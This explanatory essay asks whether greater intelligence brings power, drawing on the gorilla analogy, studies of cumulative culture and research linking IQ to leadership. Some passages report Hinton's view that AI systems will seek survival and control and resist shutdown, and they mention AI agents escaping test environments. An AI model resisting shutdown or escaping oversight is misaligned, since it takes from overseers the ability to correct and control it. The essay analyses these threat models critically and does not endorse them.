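# Does higher intelligence bring authority over the less intelligent?

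## What does it mean to say that the smarter party will rule?

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a more intelligent agent will reliably come to govern less intelligent ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, expressed this view in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports from the same conference that Hinton thinks technology companies will fail in their hope of keeping AI systems submissive, because the systems will be much smarter than people. He wants engineers to build in something like a maternal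 instinct instead, so that the systems go on caring about people they could easily overpower.

Hinton has kept to this view since, though his wording has changed slightly. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that mother and baby were the only example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, and that he had come to the maternal proposal only a few months before. At a conference in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He offered mother and baby as his model again in October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife covered by ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). In November 2026, again in Toronto, he said that there are "not many examples in nature" of such control, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. "Not many" is weaker than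 "only", but he had probably not changed his mind. He put the claim most bluntly that same month, when he warned that people will not control a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) and that it will control them, according to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, a Romanian report based on The Telegraph.

The statement of August 2025 is only that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent. Even if that is true, the smarter party might control nobody. A brilliant chemist and her less brilliant neighbour, for example, may leave each other alone for forty years. Concluding that the more intelligent will rule takes a further argument.

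### Three claims of different strength

People who say that the smarter party will rule may have any of these in mind:

- Intelligence helps in gaining power. Of two agents who are alike in everything else, the more intelligent one has the better chance of ending up with more power.
- The smarter party usually rules. In most pairs or groups whose members differ in intelligence, the more intelligent party governs.
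- The smarter party inevitably rules. Once there is a gap in intelligence, no arrangement keeps the less intelligent party in charge for long.

These are all claims about what happens, and none implies that the smarter party ought to rule. Hinton himself separates the two questions. ABC Color reported that in Tenerife he questioned whether intelligence should determine who deserves more rights.

To refute the claim that intelligence helps agents gain power, one would have to compare many otherwise similar agents and find that the more intelligent ones gained no more power than the rest. A single unintelligent king is no evidence against the claim, just as one smoker who lives to ninety is no evidence that smoking is harmless.

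Testing the claim that the smarter party usually rules requires counting cases, and the result depends on whether those cases are pairs or larger groups. In a pair, luck alone would put the smarter party in charge half the time, so "usually" has to mean clearly more than half. In a group of a hundred, luck alone would give the smartest member the top post one time in a hundred. Even if intelligence made that person twenty times as likely to get the post, someone else would still hold it in four cases out of five.

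One stable counterexample refutes the claim that the smarter party will inevitably rule. Read literally, the claim fails in any office where a manager directs someone brighter. Its defenders can answer that they mean a large gap in intelligence, as Hinton has. The blog essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* transcribes a podcast exchange in which he asked for examples of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing", and the host, Alex Kantrowitz, answered zero. Limiting the claim to large gaps excludes the manager, but it also excludes nearly all the evidence from human careers. That leaves little besides adults with small children and humans with other animals, and a lack of exceptions among so few kinds of case is weaker support than it sounds. Defenders can also say that the smarter party will rule eventually, but without a time limit no observation could count against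 that. A testable version therefore has to state both the size of the gap and the period.

A person can be badly frightened of AI without believing that the smarter party will inevitably rule. Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, Egan noted in 2025, though extinction is a different outcome from losing control.

### Power, authority and control

"Rule" can mean power, authority or control, which usually go together. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. Authority is power that rests on others accepting one's right to direct them. Control is the ability to determine what a particular agent does, or to stop it, whether or not it accepts this.

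Suppose that, during an epidemic, a health minister has a scientific adviser who understands the disease far better than she does and would also beat her on any intelligence test. When the minister orders schools to close, head teachers close them because they accept that a minister may give such an order. She has authority over the schools, and the adviser has none. But if he chooses which options reach her and quietly leaves out the one he dislikes, he has a good deal of power over the schools despite having no authority over them. The minister, in turn, has control over his work because she can dismiss him whether he agrees or not. If a head teacher refuses to recognise her order, she no longer has authority at that school and needs control, through inspectors or the police, to close it.

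Most people would say that the minister governs here, but they might hesitate if they learned that the adviser had settled every decision for a year by choosing which options to present. An observer cannot tell which of them governs until they disagree and one of them gets their way.

We may therefore learn little about one of these relationships from evidence about another. Humans control gorillas, for instance, but have no authority over them, since gorillas have never accepted anyone's right to direct them.

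### How a definition can settle the question in advance

Intelligence is the harder word to define. One popular definition is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, but this makes it nearly true that the smarter party will rule, whatever the facts are.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of "achieving goals in general". They score an agent by the total reward it can expect to collect in each environment that a computer could simulate. Its intelligence is the sum of these scores, with simpler environments counting more. Each additional bit (a one or a zero) in the shortest computer program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact intelligence this way,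 because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

An agent that scores very high on this scale would be good at getting what it wants in almost any environment. Where that requires power over others, it would tend to be good at gaining power. Saying that such an agent tends to prevail therefore mostly repeats the definition.

In conversation, people use an even looser definition. They drop the range of environments and look only at who gets their way in the world as it is. This counts everything an agent's position brings as part of its intelligence, so rulers qualify as geniuses. It has the absurd implications that Genghis Khan was more intelligent than Isaac Newton and that a president loses much of her intelligence when her term ends. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the second absurdity because it compares agents that start from the same position, so an office or an army is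 part of the environment rather than the agent.

IQ tests measure something narrower. A typical test contains puzzles with patterns, words, numbers and short-term memory, and the score compares a person's performance with that of other people of about the same age. The score doesn't depend on how often a person gets their way, so people with high scores could turn out to be powerful, powerless or average. If intelligence means IQ, then the assumption that the smarter party will rule is an empirical claim and could be false. But because the scale rests on comparison with other humans, it gives no meaningful number for a gorilla or an AI system. Those cases require the broader idea behind the tests, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and rougher measures of it.

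An argument fails if "intelligent" changes meaning between its premises. Someone says that AI systems will soon be more intelligent than people, and points to their results in mathematics and programming. Here, intelligence is roughly what the tests measure. The same person then says that the more intelligent agent gets its way, which sounds obvious because it is close to a tautology when intelligence means achieving goals. It doesn't follow from these two premises that AI systems will get their way.

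One serious reply is that a system that learns anything quickly could also learn persuasion, strategy and politics, and would then be intelligent in the broad sense as well as the narrow one. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about what an ability to learn leads to, which evidence can support or undermine. It doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

### Measuring the link between intelligence and power

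Studies of people usually report such evidence with the help of two statistics, the standard deviation and the correlation.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For example, if five employees have IQs of 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115, their average is 100, and their distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 points. The squares of these distances average 100, and the SD is the square root of that average, which is 10. Most IQ tests set the population average at 100 and the SD at 15 (some use 16). On the usual scale, a person with an IQ of 130 is therefore two SDs above the average and scores higher than about 98 people in 100.

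The correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when every point lies on a rising line, −1 when every point lies on a falling line, and 0 when there is no straight-line tendency. If the five employees, in the same order, direct 6, 2, 5, 4 and 8 members of staff, the average is 5 and the SD is 2. For each employee, we subtract the average IQ from their IQ and the average staff number from their staff number, then multiply the two differences. These products average 8. Dividing 8 by the product of the two SDs (10 × 2) gives an r of 0.4.

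A correlation of 0.4 is substantial by the standards of research on people. The employee with the highest IQ directs the most staff, but the one with the lowest IQ directs the second most. The five employees form ten pairs, and the brighter employee directs more staff in six of them.

Large populations behave much the same way. If intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people has more power about 63 times in 100. A correlation of 0.2 lowers that to 56 times in 100, and it would take a correlation of about 0.95 to raise it to 90. So a correlation that is strong evidence that intelligence helps may be only modest evidence that the smarter party usually rules, and no evidence that it inevitably does.

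A correlation does not show what causes what. Having wealthy parents, for example, might improve both a child's test scores and the child's chances of high office. A correlation also describes only the people in the data, so a pattern among people with IQs between 85 and 130 could continue, flatten or reverse far outside that range.

### From intelligence to rule in three steps

According to a November 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, Hinton argued on American television that humans are the most powerful creatures on earth because of their brains, not their strength, and that they will lose control once AI has the better brain. This argument goes directly from intelligence to control. It helps to split it into steps, because each step can fail separately.

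The more intelligent agent must first be able to take control, and most of Hinton's comparisons are about this ability. He said in Las Vegas that AI systems might one day manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Field reported that in Toronto he likened human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and added that the gap in intelligence could be much greater than that.

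The smarter party must also have a reason to take control. Many people who could run a department would hate to do it. Hinton argues that a smart AI system will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control", as Rogelberg quoted him. Philosophers and AI researchers call these instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with whatever else it wants. Hinton reasons that a system will work out for itself that it should resist being switched off, because it cannot finish the task people gave it if it no longer exists. Yet he also says that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things". High intelligence therefore guarantees neither goals that suit people nor a wish to rule them. His own example of a mother and her baby depends on this, because the mother is able to ignore her baby and has the opportunity every night, but does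 not want to.

Others think the reason might never arise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants to build AI that makes predictions and gives advice but does not act, a plan that Hinton describes with some hope in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN in 2025 that Hinton's maternal model was "the wrong way to frame it", and spoke of AI as a powerful tool that people have a responsibility to use well. If AI remains a tool with no aims of its own, there is no second party that could rule, but whether it will remain one is disputed.

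Finally, the smarter party needs an opportunity. A prisoner may be cleverer than all the guards and want to escape, but still be unable to get through a locked door. An AI system would need access to resources such as money, computers, networks or people willing to carry out its instructions, and those able to stop it would have to fail or not try. In August 2026, after several AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Hinton expected more such escapes. But he also thought that people might still manage to make AI systems benevolent "because we're still in control" (quoted in Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

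If each step had a 90% chance of holding once the ones before it held, all three together would hold about 73% of the time. A claim that something will "inevitably" happen requires certainty at every step. The claim that intelligence helps requires only that more intelligence makes the whole sequence more likely. The steps also affect one another, because ability can create opportunity. A clever enough prisoner, for example, may talk a guard into opening the door. Sometimes other people supply the opportunity without being asked, by electing someone, promoting them or giving them the password to the bank account, so a person can end up in charge without having wanted it much.

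## Why do humans decide the fate of gorillas?

Humans now largely determine whether gorillas survive, though they never set out to rule them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that AI could put people in the same position. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans about ten million years ago. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", he writes, as quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book. The gorilla problem, as he calls it, is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with much more intelligent machines.

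The worry predates the name "gorilla problem". In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, a prediction Russell cites in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas to make the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), five years before Russell's book.

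### The argument in steps

Neither Russell nor Bostrom numbers his premises, but the argument they share goes roughly like this:

1. Humans have far more say than gorillas in whether gorillas survive.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. If greater intelligence gave humans this power over gorillas, it would give sufficiently intelligent machines similar power over humans.
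4. People may well build such machines.
5. If they do, the fate of humanity will depend more on the machines than on people.

The conclusion leaves open whether the machines would treat people well. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which quotes Russell's passage, argues for a disastrous outcome only by also assuming that the machine pursues a goal almost everyone would reject and that it resists correction and shutdown.

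The premise that intelligence explains human power looks most convincing once we rule out physical strength. Bostrom said in a TED talk, quoted in The Daily Grail's *Philosopher Says We Should Begin Planning Now*, that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet its fate depends more on humans than on chimpanzees. Gorillas are stronger still. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) describes humans as a "physically inferior, but intellectually superior species" whose rise pushed its relatives to the margins. Humans vastly outnumber gorillas today, but that is at least as much a result of human power as a cause of it.

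Human decisions even explain why some gorilla populations fare better than others, a difference that nobody attributes to intelligence. The Jane Goodall Institute (2016) reported that Grauer's gorillas, which live in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, had declined by 77% since 1994. It blames hunting around mining sites, forest loss and wildlife trafficking, among other causes. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s but have since recovered to around 1,000, which Information Matters credits to conservation.

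The miners and hunters wanted ore, meat and land, and had no wish to govern gorillas. So a more capable party may end up deciding whether others live even if it has no interest in ruling them. It may be enough that it wants the same land and does not much care who else lives there.

### A wide gap does not always bring control

Many writers take the link between intelligence and dominance for granted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on regulating AI, introduces it with the word "given" and offers no argument for it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith shares the worry about AI but is more careful, calling the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He explicitly leaves out success in achieving objectives, so for him whether intelligence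 brings power is a factual question.

Chimpanzees, he notes, are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. The same is true of almost any two species. Ravens do not govern pigeons, and dolphins eat some herring but do not govern them. If greater intelligence usually brought one species power over another, many species should govern others, but humans appear to be the only one that does.

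Carlsmith adds that even human control over other species has limits. People have fought malaria-carrying mosquitoes for more than a century, and malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year. Mosquitoes are surely less intelligent than gorillas, but they are harder to control because they are tiny and breed within days. A gorilla is large, easy to find and has a baby only every four years or so. Gorillas depend on human goodwill partly because of these traits, and not only because they are less intelligent than humans.

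### Culture as the rival explanation

The main competing explanation is that humans dominate because they inherit knowledge. Many animals learn from one another, but humans have cumulative culture, meaning that their knowledge and tools build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Humans pass this knowledge on through language and use it by cooperating on a large scale. A hunter who shoots a gorilla almost certainly could not have made the rifle, smelted its steel or worked out the chemistry of the cartridge.

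Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his best evidence comes from explorers stranded in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, and the ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The 105 men still alive in April 1848 abandoned the ships, and all of them died. Inuit had lived in that region for centuries and knew how to hunt seals at breathing holes, build snow houses and sew fur clothing. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit and then completed the passage.

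Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861 and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it neutralized most of the poison. The explorers copied only part of the method, and Burke and Wills starved or fell ill despite eating their fill. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

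There is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked techniques that nobody could work out alone in a single winter. Franklin's case is weaker evidence for this, because over a hundred sick men had arrived in country that fed only small, scattered groups, and skilled Inuit hunters might also have failed to feed them. This objection is weaker for Burke's party, which had shrunk to three by the end. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, thinks a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

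Henrich's explorers were all human. Their deaths show that intelligence can be useless without the right culture, but a chimpanzee would not have learned to prepare nardoo even after twenty years beside the Yandruwandha. To find out what humans bring to culture, we need to compare species.

### Toddlers and apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem by copying a solution they had been shown.

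| Group | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children, aged two and a half | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children led clearly only on the social tasks, whereas they should have led on both kinds if humans had more general intelligence. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann's team therefore concluded that the results did not support the idea of a general advantage. The team proposed instead that human children develop a special talent for learning from others early on, which gives them access to everything else.

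The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children more on social tasks than on physical ones. The tests may also be too blunt to detect important differences in ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes, although monkeys have far smaller brains. If macaques score about as well as chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers may not show that the two understand the physical world equally well. Since that study, researchers have used all or part of the battery on ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

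Toddlers also have most of their development ahead of them. Adults would score close to 100% on the physical tasks, and the experiment cannot show how much of that improvement comes from brain growth and how much from years of instruction.

Even with this result, intelligence remains part of the explanation. If intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, it includes learning from others. A child who picks up a trick by watching is, in one respect, more intelligent than an ape who has to discover it. The experiment narrows down which part of intelligence made the difference, and that part has little to do with solving puzzles on one's own.

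### Three hundred thousand years of modern brains

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, objects in his online book *Better without AI* that intelligence does not explain when humans became powerful. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Human brains did not improve at that point, so he thinks the cause was probably cultural.

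Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that early *Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as ours around 300,000 years ago. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000 years ago, so our species had neither for more than 95% of its history. Humans today have less genetic diversity than chimpanzees, which suggests that our ancestors' breeding population was small for much of that time.

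The archaeological record doesn't support the claim that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees until a few thousand years ago. At Barnham in eastern England, people (probably early Neanderthals) seem to have made fire about 400,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* crossed open sea to reach Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and perhaps 65,000. Humans lived in the Siberian Arctic more than 30,000 years ago, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after humans arrived. Archaeologists still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed, but no one attributes comparable extinctions to chimpanzees. The term "modern brains" also needs some qualification, because the human braincase took on its present rounded shape only gradually, between roughly 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

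A weaker version of Chapman's point holds. Better brains did not bring dominance quickly, and dominance grew enormously while brains hardly changed. Bostrom can accept both claims, because in *Superintelligence* he describes the human advantage in general intelligence as modest and says that it led to language, technology and complex social organisation, which compounded over the generations.

Compounding growth is hard to notice for a very long time. Suppose that human power had doubled every 20,000 years. Over 300,000 years, it would have doubled 15 times, a 32,768-fold increase, and half of the final total would have come in the last 20,000 years. A slow start is therefore compatible with the idea that a change in the brain started the growth, but it counts against the idea that a new kind of mind takes over soon after it appears.

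### Does culture need a clever brain?

The reply to Henrich and Chapman is that an animal needs certain abilities before it can absorb human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee named Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son, treating the two alike as far as they could. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey simple commands, sometimes sooner than the boy, but she never learned to speak. Chimpanzees lack the vocal control for speech, so later researchers tried sign language. Their apes learned many signs but nothing that most linguists would accept as grammar. Although all these apes were surrounded by human culture, they could absorb only a little of it.

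Intelligence and culture probably also helped each other evolve. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others is under stronger pressure to evolve a better brain. But two species are a very small sample, and they differ in more than sociability.

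Human dominance therefore seems to have required both brains and culture. Gua was raised in human culture but lacked the brain to make use of it, while the explorers had human brains but not the relevant culture. The gorilla argument depends on intelligence being a cause of human power, which the evidence supports. The argument would be stronger if intelligence were sufficient, but the evidence is against that.

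The size of the biological difference needed is less certain. An article in Discover Magazine argues that it was fairly small, and that language, writing and music evolved culturally to suit brains that had not evolved for them. If so, a small step in ability led to a huge difference in power because it happened to cross a threshold. A further step of the same size might do much less if it crossed no threshold.

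Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues against the analogy between humans' advantage over chimpanzees and AI's possible advantage over humans. He grants that there is a lot of truth in the claim that humans are individually smarter than chimpanzees. But he argues that humans are ahead in understanding and technology mainly because they have symbolic language and cumulative innovation, which chimpanzees lack. He calls this a "zero-to-one" difference that cannot happen twice, since people would still have language even if an AI system used it far better.

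### Machines that inherit the library

Developers train current AI systems on enormous amounts of text, code and images, so a new model takes in within months much of what people took thousands of years to write down. This changes what Chapman's objection implies for AI. If humans had to wait so long because knowledge accumulates slowly, an AI that starts with that knowledge does not have to repeat the wait.

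AI's inheritance of human knowledge also makes it less like the human in the gorilla story. Humans and gorillas share no body of knowledge; a gorilla cannot read a logging permit, let alone object to it. People and AI systems draw on largely the same knowledge, and people can study, copy and use much of what an AI system adds to it. People would lose some of this advantage if the additions became too difficult for anyone to follow.

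The library doesn't contain everything, either. Franklin's ships carried well over a thousand books, and none of them taught the crew how to live on King William Island. Much practical knowledge exists only in people's skills and habits, or inside organisations, and an AI system would have to get it from them or find it by trial and error. But that is a matter of access and time, and a system that could run experiments and share the results among many copies of itself could build up its own culture. It is a further question whether even higher intelligence would speed up this process as much as the first human step did.

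### Do cleverer nations do better?

If intelligence has its effect mainly through groups, that effect should show up when we compare human societies. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score matters about six times as much for its prosperity as a person's own score does for their pay. One extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages for an individual, but roughly 6% higher output per person for a country. Over 15 points, this compounds to about 16% higher wages and 140% higher output per person.

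The correlation with income is also higher for countries than for individuals. It is often around 0.7 between national average scores and national income (on a logarithmic scale), against perhaps 0.3 between individuals' scores and their incomes. Part of this difference is statistical, because illness, luck and a taste for badly paid work weaken the correlation among individuals but largely cancel out in a country's average. Averaging could therefore raise the correlation even if clever people did nothing for their neighbours, but it would not by itself turn 1% into 6%.

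Jones attributes the larger figure to spillovers. He argues that people with higher scores tend to save and cooperate more, which benefits everyone around them. In 2008 he reviewed experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This suggests that intelligence can help people work together, which is how Henrich thinks humans got ahead. But students at selective universities may also differ in other ways.

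The national figures have serious problems. Many of them go back to Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published average IQs for 185 countries in 2002. They had test results for only 81 countries and filled in the other 104 from neighbouring or similar ones. Some of the test results came from small or unrepresentative groups. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the published studies in 2010 and arrived at about 82. At 6% a point, that 12-point difference would double a country's predicted income.

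Even accurate figures would not show whether higher test scores make countries richer or result from wealth. Schooling, nutrition and freedom from disease all raise scores, and rich countries can afford more of each. Average scores in many industrialised countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Jones can answer that he does not need Lynn's data. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used international school tests in mathematics and science and found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000. These tests are much better evidence than Lynn's data, but they cover few of the poorest countries, and good schools may be a sign of good government, which could also explain the growth.

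A country can be richer than its neighbours without ruling them. Singapore's fifteen-year-olds came first in mathematics, reading and science in the international PISA tests of 2022, and the country is several times richer per person than Malaysia or Indonesia. Yet none of the three governs another. This has more to do with Singapore's population of about six million and the borders that all three states recognise than with test scores.

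### One case, and no institutions

Humans and gorillas are a single case. Chimpanzees and orangutans do not add further cases, because humans dominate them too, and for the same reasons. The closest thing to a second case is the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their territory. But their brains were at least as large as ours, and nobody knows which of the two was more intelligent.

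The case of humans and gorillas shows that a strong, well-established species is not necessarily safe from a physically weaker one. It also supports the claim that intelligence helps in gaining power, at least where it allows culture to accumulate. But a single example cannot show how often smarter parties come to rule, or that they inevitably do.

Gorillas and humans have never shared an institution. Gorillas never employed, paid, licensed or sued humans, and had no way to dismiss them. Russell accepts in *Defining Intelligence* that the analogy between gorillas' position with humans and humans' position with AI is "not exact", because gorillas did not consciously design humans. Carlsmith considers this the more important weakness, since people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what power they give them. Bostrom says our one advantage is that "we get to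 make the first move".

None of the three takes much comfort from it. Carlsmith says that whether that control will be good enough is a substantially further question. Russell complained in an interview (Russell and Woodson, 2020) that no one had yet come up with even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines forever. He also proposed there an option that gorillas never had, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people switch them off.

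## Do more intelligent people become leaders?

More intelligent people are somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link is weak. The standard estimate comes from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), a meta-analysis that pooled 151 samples from earlier studies, with 40,652 people in all. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.17.

### From 0.17 to 0.27

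This raw figure is probably too low, and Judge and colleagues made two corrections to it.

The first correction was for measurement error. A person may take an intelligence test on a bad day, and colleagues who rate someone's leadership will not quite agree with one another. Random errors like these make the measured correlation weaker than any real one. To correct for this, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. (A measure's reliability is the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same thing.) With reliabilities of, say, 0.9 for the tests and 0.73 for the leadership ratings, they would divide 0.17 by 0.81 and get 0.21, the figure that Judge and colleagues reached.

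The second correction was for range restriction. A study of army officers leaves out everyone who failed the army's entrance test. If all the people in a sample are fairly bright, they differ little in intelligence, and such small differences cannot explain much about who leads. Researchers therefore calculate what the correlation would be if scores in the sample varied as much as they do in the whole population. If the IQs in a sample had a standard deviation of 11.5 points instead of 15, for example, a correlation of 0.21 would become 0.27, which was Judge's final figure.

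Researchers disagree about how far to trust this second step, because they often have to guess how varied the original pool of people was. In 2022, Paul Sackett, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues argued that studies of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance had overcorrected for decades, and cut the usual estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) pooled only studies from this century and found a correlation of 0.22. If studies of leadership have overcorrected too, the true correlation may be closer to 0.21 than to 0.27.

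Even a correlation of 0.27 leaves most of the differences in leadership between people unexplained. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in leadership (the square of its standard deviation) that a straight-line relationship with intelligence accounts for, which is about 7%. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people still ranks higher in leadership about 59 times in 100.

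Psychologists used to think the link was much stronger. In 1986, Robert Lord and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.50, which would account for 25% of the variance. Many of their studies came from a 1959 review, and they looked only at whether other people saw someone as a leader. Judge and colleagues added many more studies and also counted how well leaders performed. The wider definition doesn't explain the whole drop, because Judge's estimate for becoming a leader is also only about half of Lord's. The early studies were probably too few to give a reliable average.

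### Seeming clever

The correlation between intelligence and leadership depends heavily on how researchers measure intelligence. Judge and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.60 when people rated one another's intelligence, but only about 0.18 when they took written tests. The ratings account for 36% of the variance in leadership, and the test scores for about 3%.

One explanation is that groups choose people who seem clever. According to implicit leadership theory, people accept someone as a leader when that person resembles their mental picture of a typical leader, which usually includes intelligence. But group members don't usually know each other's test scores, so they judge intelligence by signs such as confidence, vocabulary and quick answers, which a person of average intelligence may also have.

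In a 2009 experiment, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had small groups of students solve mathematics problems together. Students with dominant personalities gained more influence, and the others thought them more competent than they were. The dominant students offered more answers, though not better ones. In 94% of cases, the group settled on the first answer anyone suggested.

Being in charge may also make people seem more intelligent. Someone who has watched a colleague run a project for a year may assume she is clever because she is in charge. If the same people rate both her intelligence and her leadership, one good impression may raise both ratings, which would inflate the 0.60. Raters may also notice useful abilities that written tests miss, such as judging when to drop a plan. The figures therefore don't show that seeming clever matters more than three times as much as being clever,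 but the gap between them is so wide that seeming clever probably matters in its own right.

### Becoming a leader and leading well

Psychologists distinguish between leader emergence and leader effectiveness because a person can be good at getting a position but bad at using it. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* describes emergence as gaining influence in a group and taking on the role of leader, and effectiveness as directing the group successfully once in that role.

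To study who emerges as a leader, psychologists often give several people a problem to discuss without appointing a leader, and see who takes charge. They have used these leaderless discussions for more than sixty years, according to *Who emerges as a leader?* by Ensari, Riggio and colleagues. To study how effective a leader is, they either ask people to rate the leader or measure what the group achieves.

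With intelligence tests, and after both corrections, Judge and colleagues obtained these correlations:

| What the study measured | Correlation with tested intelligence | How often the more intelligent of two people does better |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging as leader | 0.25 | 58 times in 100 |
| Effectiveness, as others perceive it | 0.17 | 55 times in 100 |
| Group performance, measured objectively | 0.33 | 61 times in 100 |

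(The last column again assumes bell curves.)

The figure for emergence is the most relevant to whether intelligence brings power. It suggests that intelligence helps, but that the smartest person usually doesn't end up in charge. In a group of five, a correlation of 0.25 raises the most intelligent member's chance of leading from 20% to only about 29%, so someone less intelligent leads in roughly seven groups out of ten.

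Long-term studies make it less likely that leadership produces the high scores. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of research on gifted children, puts the correlation between intelligence and leadership at around 0.20 across several meta-analyses and also cites evidence that ability in childhood predicts leadership in adulthood. In 2015, for example, Michael Daly and colleagues found that, among about 17,000 people in Britain who had taken tests as children, those who had scored one standard deviation higher were about six percentage points more likely to hold a leadership role as adults. Holding such a role as an adult cannot have raised their childhood scores, although their parents' money might have helped with both.

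Among leaders who took intelligence tests, scores had a correlation of 0.33 with group performance, almost twice their correlation with perceived effectiveness. This is the strongest evidence that intelligence does more than improve a leader's image. If it only made leaders look good, it should correlate most strongly with other people's opinions of them and not at all with objective results such as sales figures and completed tasks. Perhaps colleagues fail to notice some of what an intelligent leader contributes.

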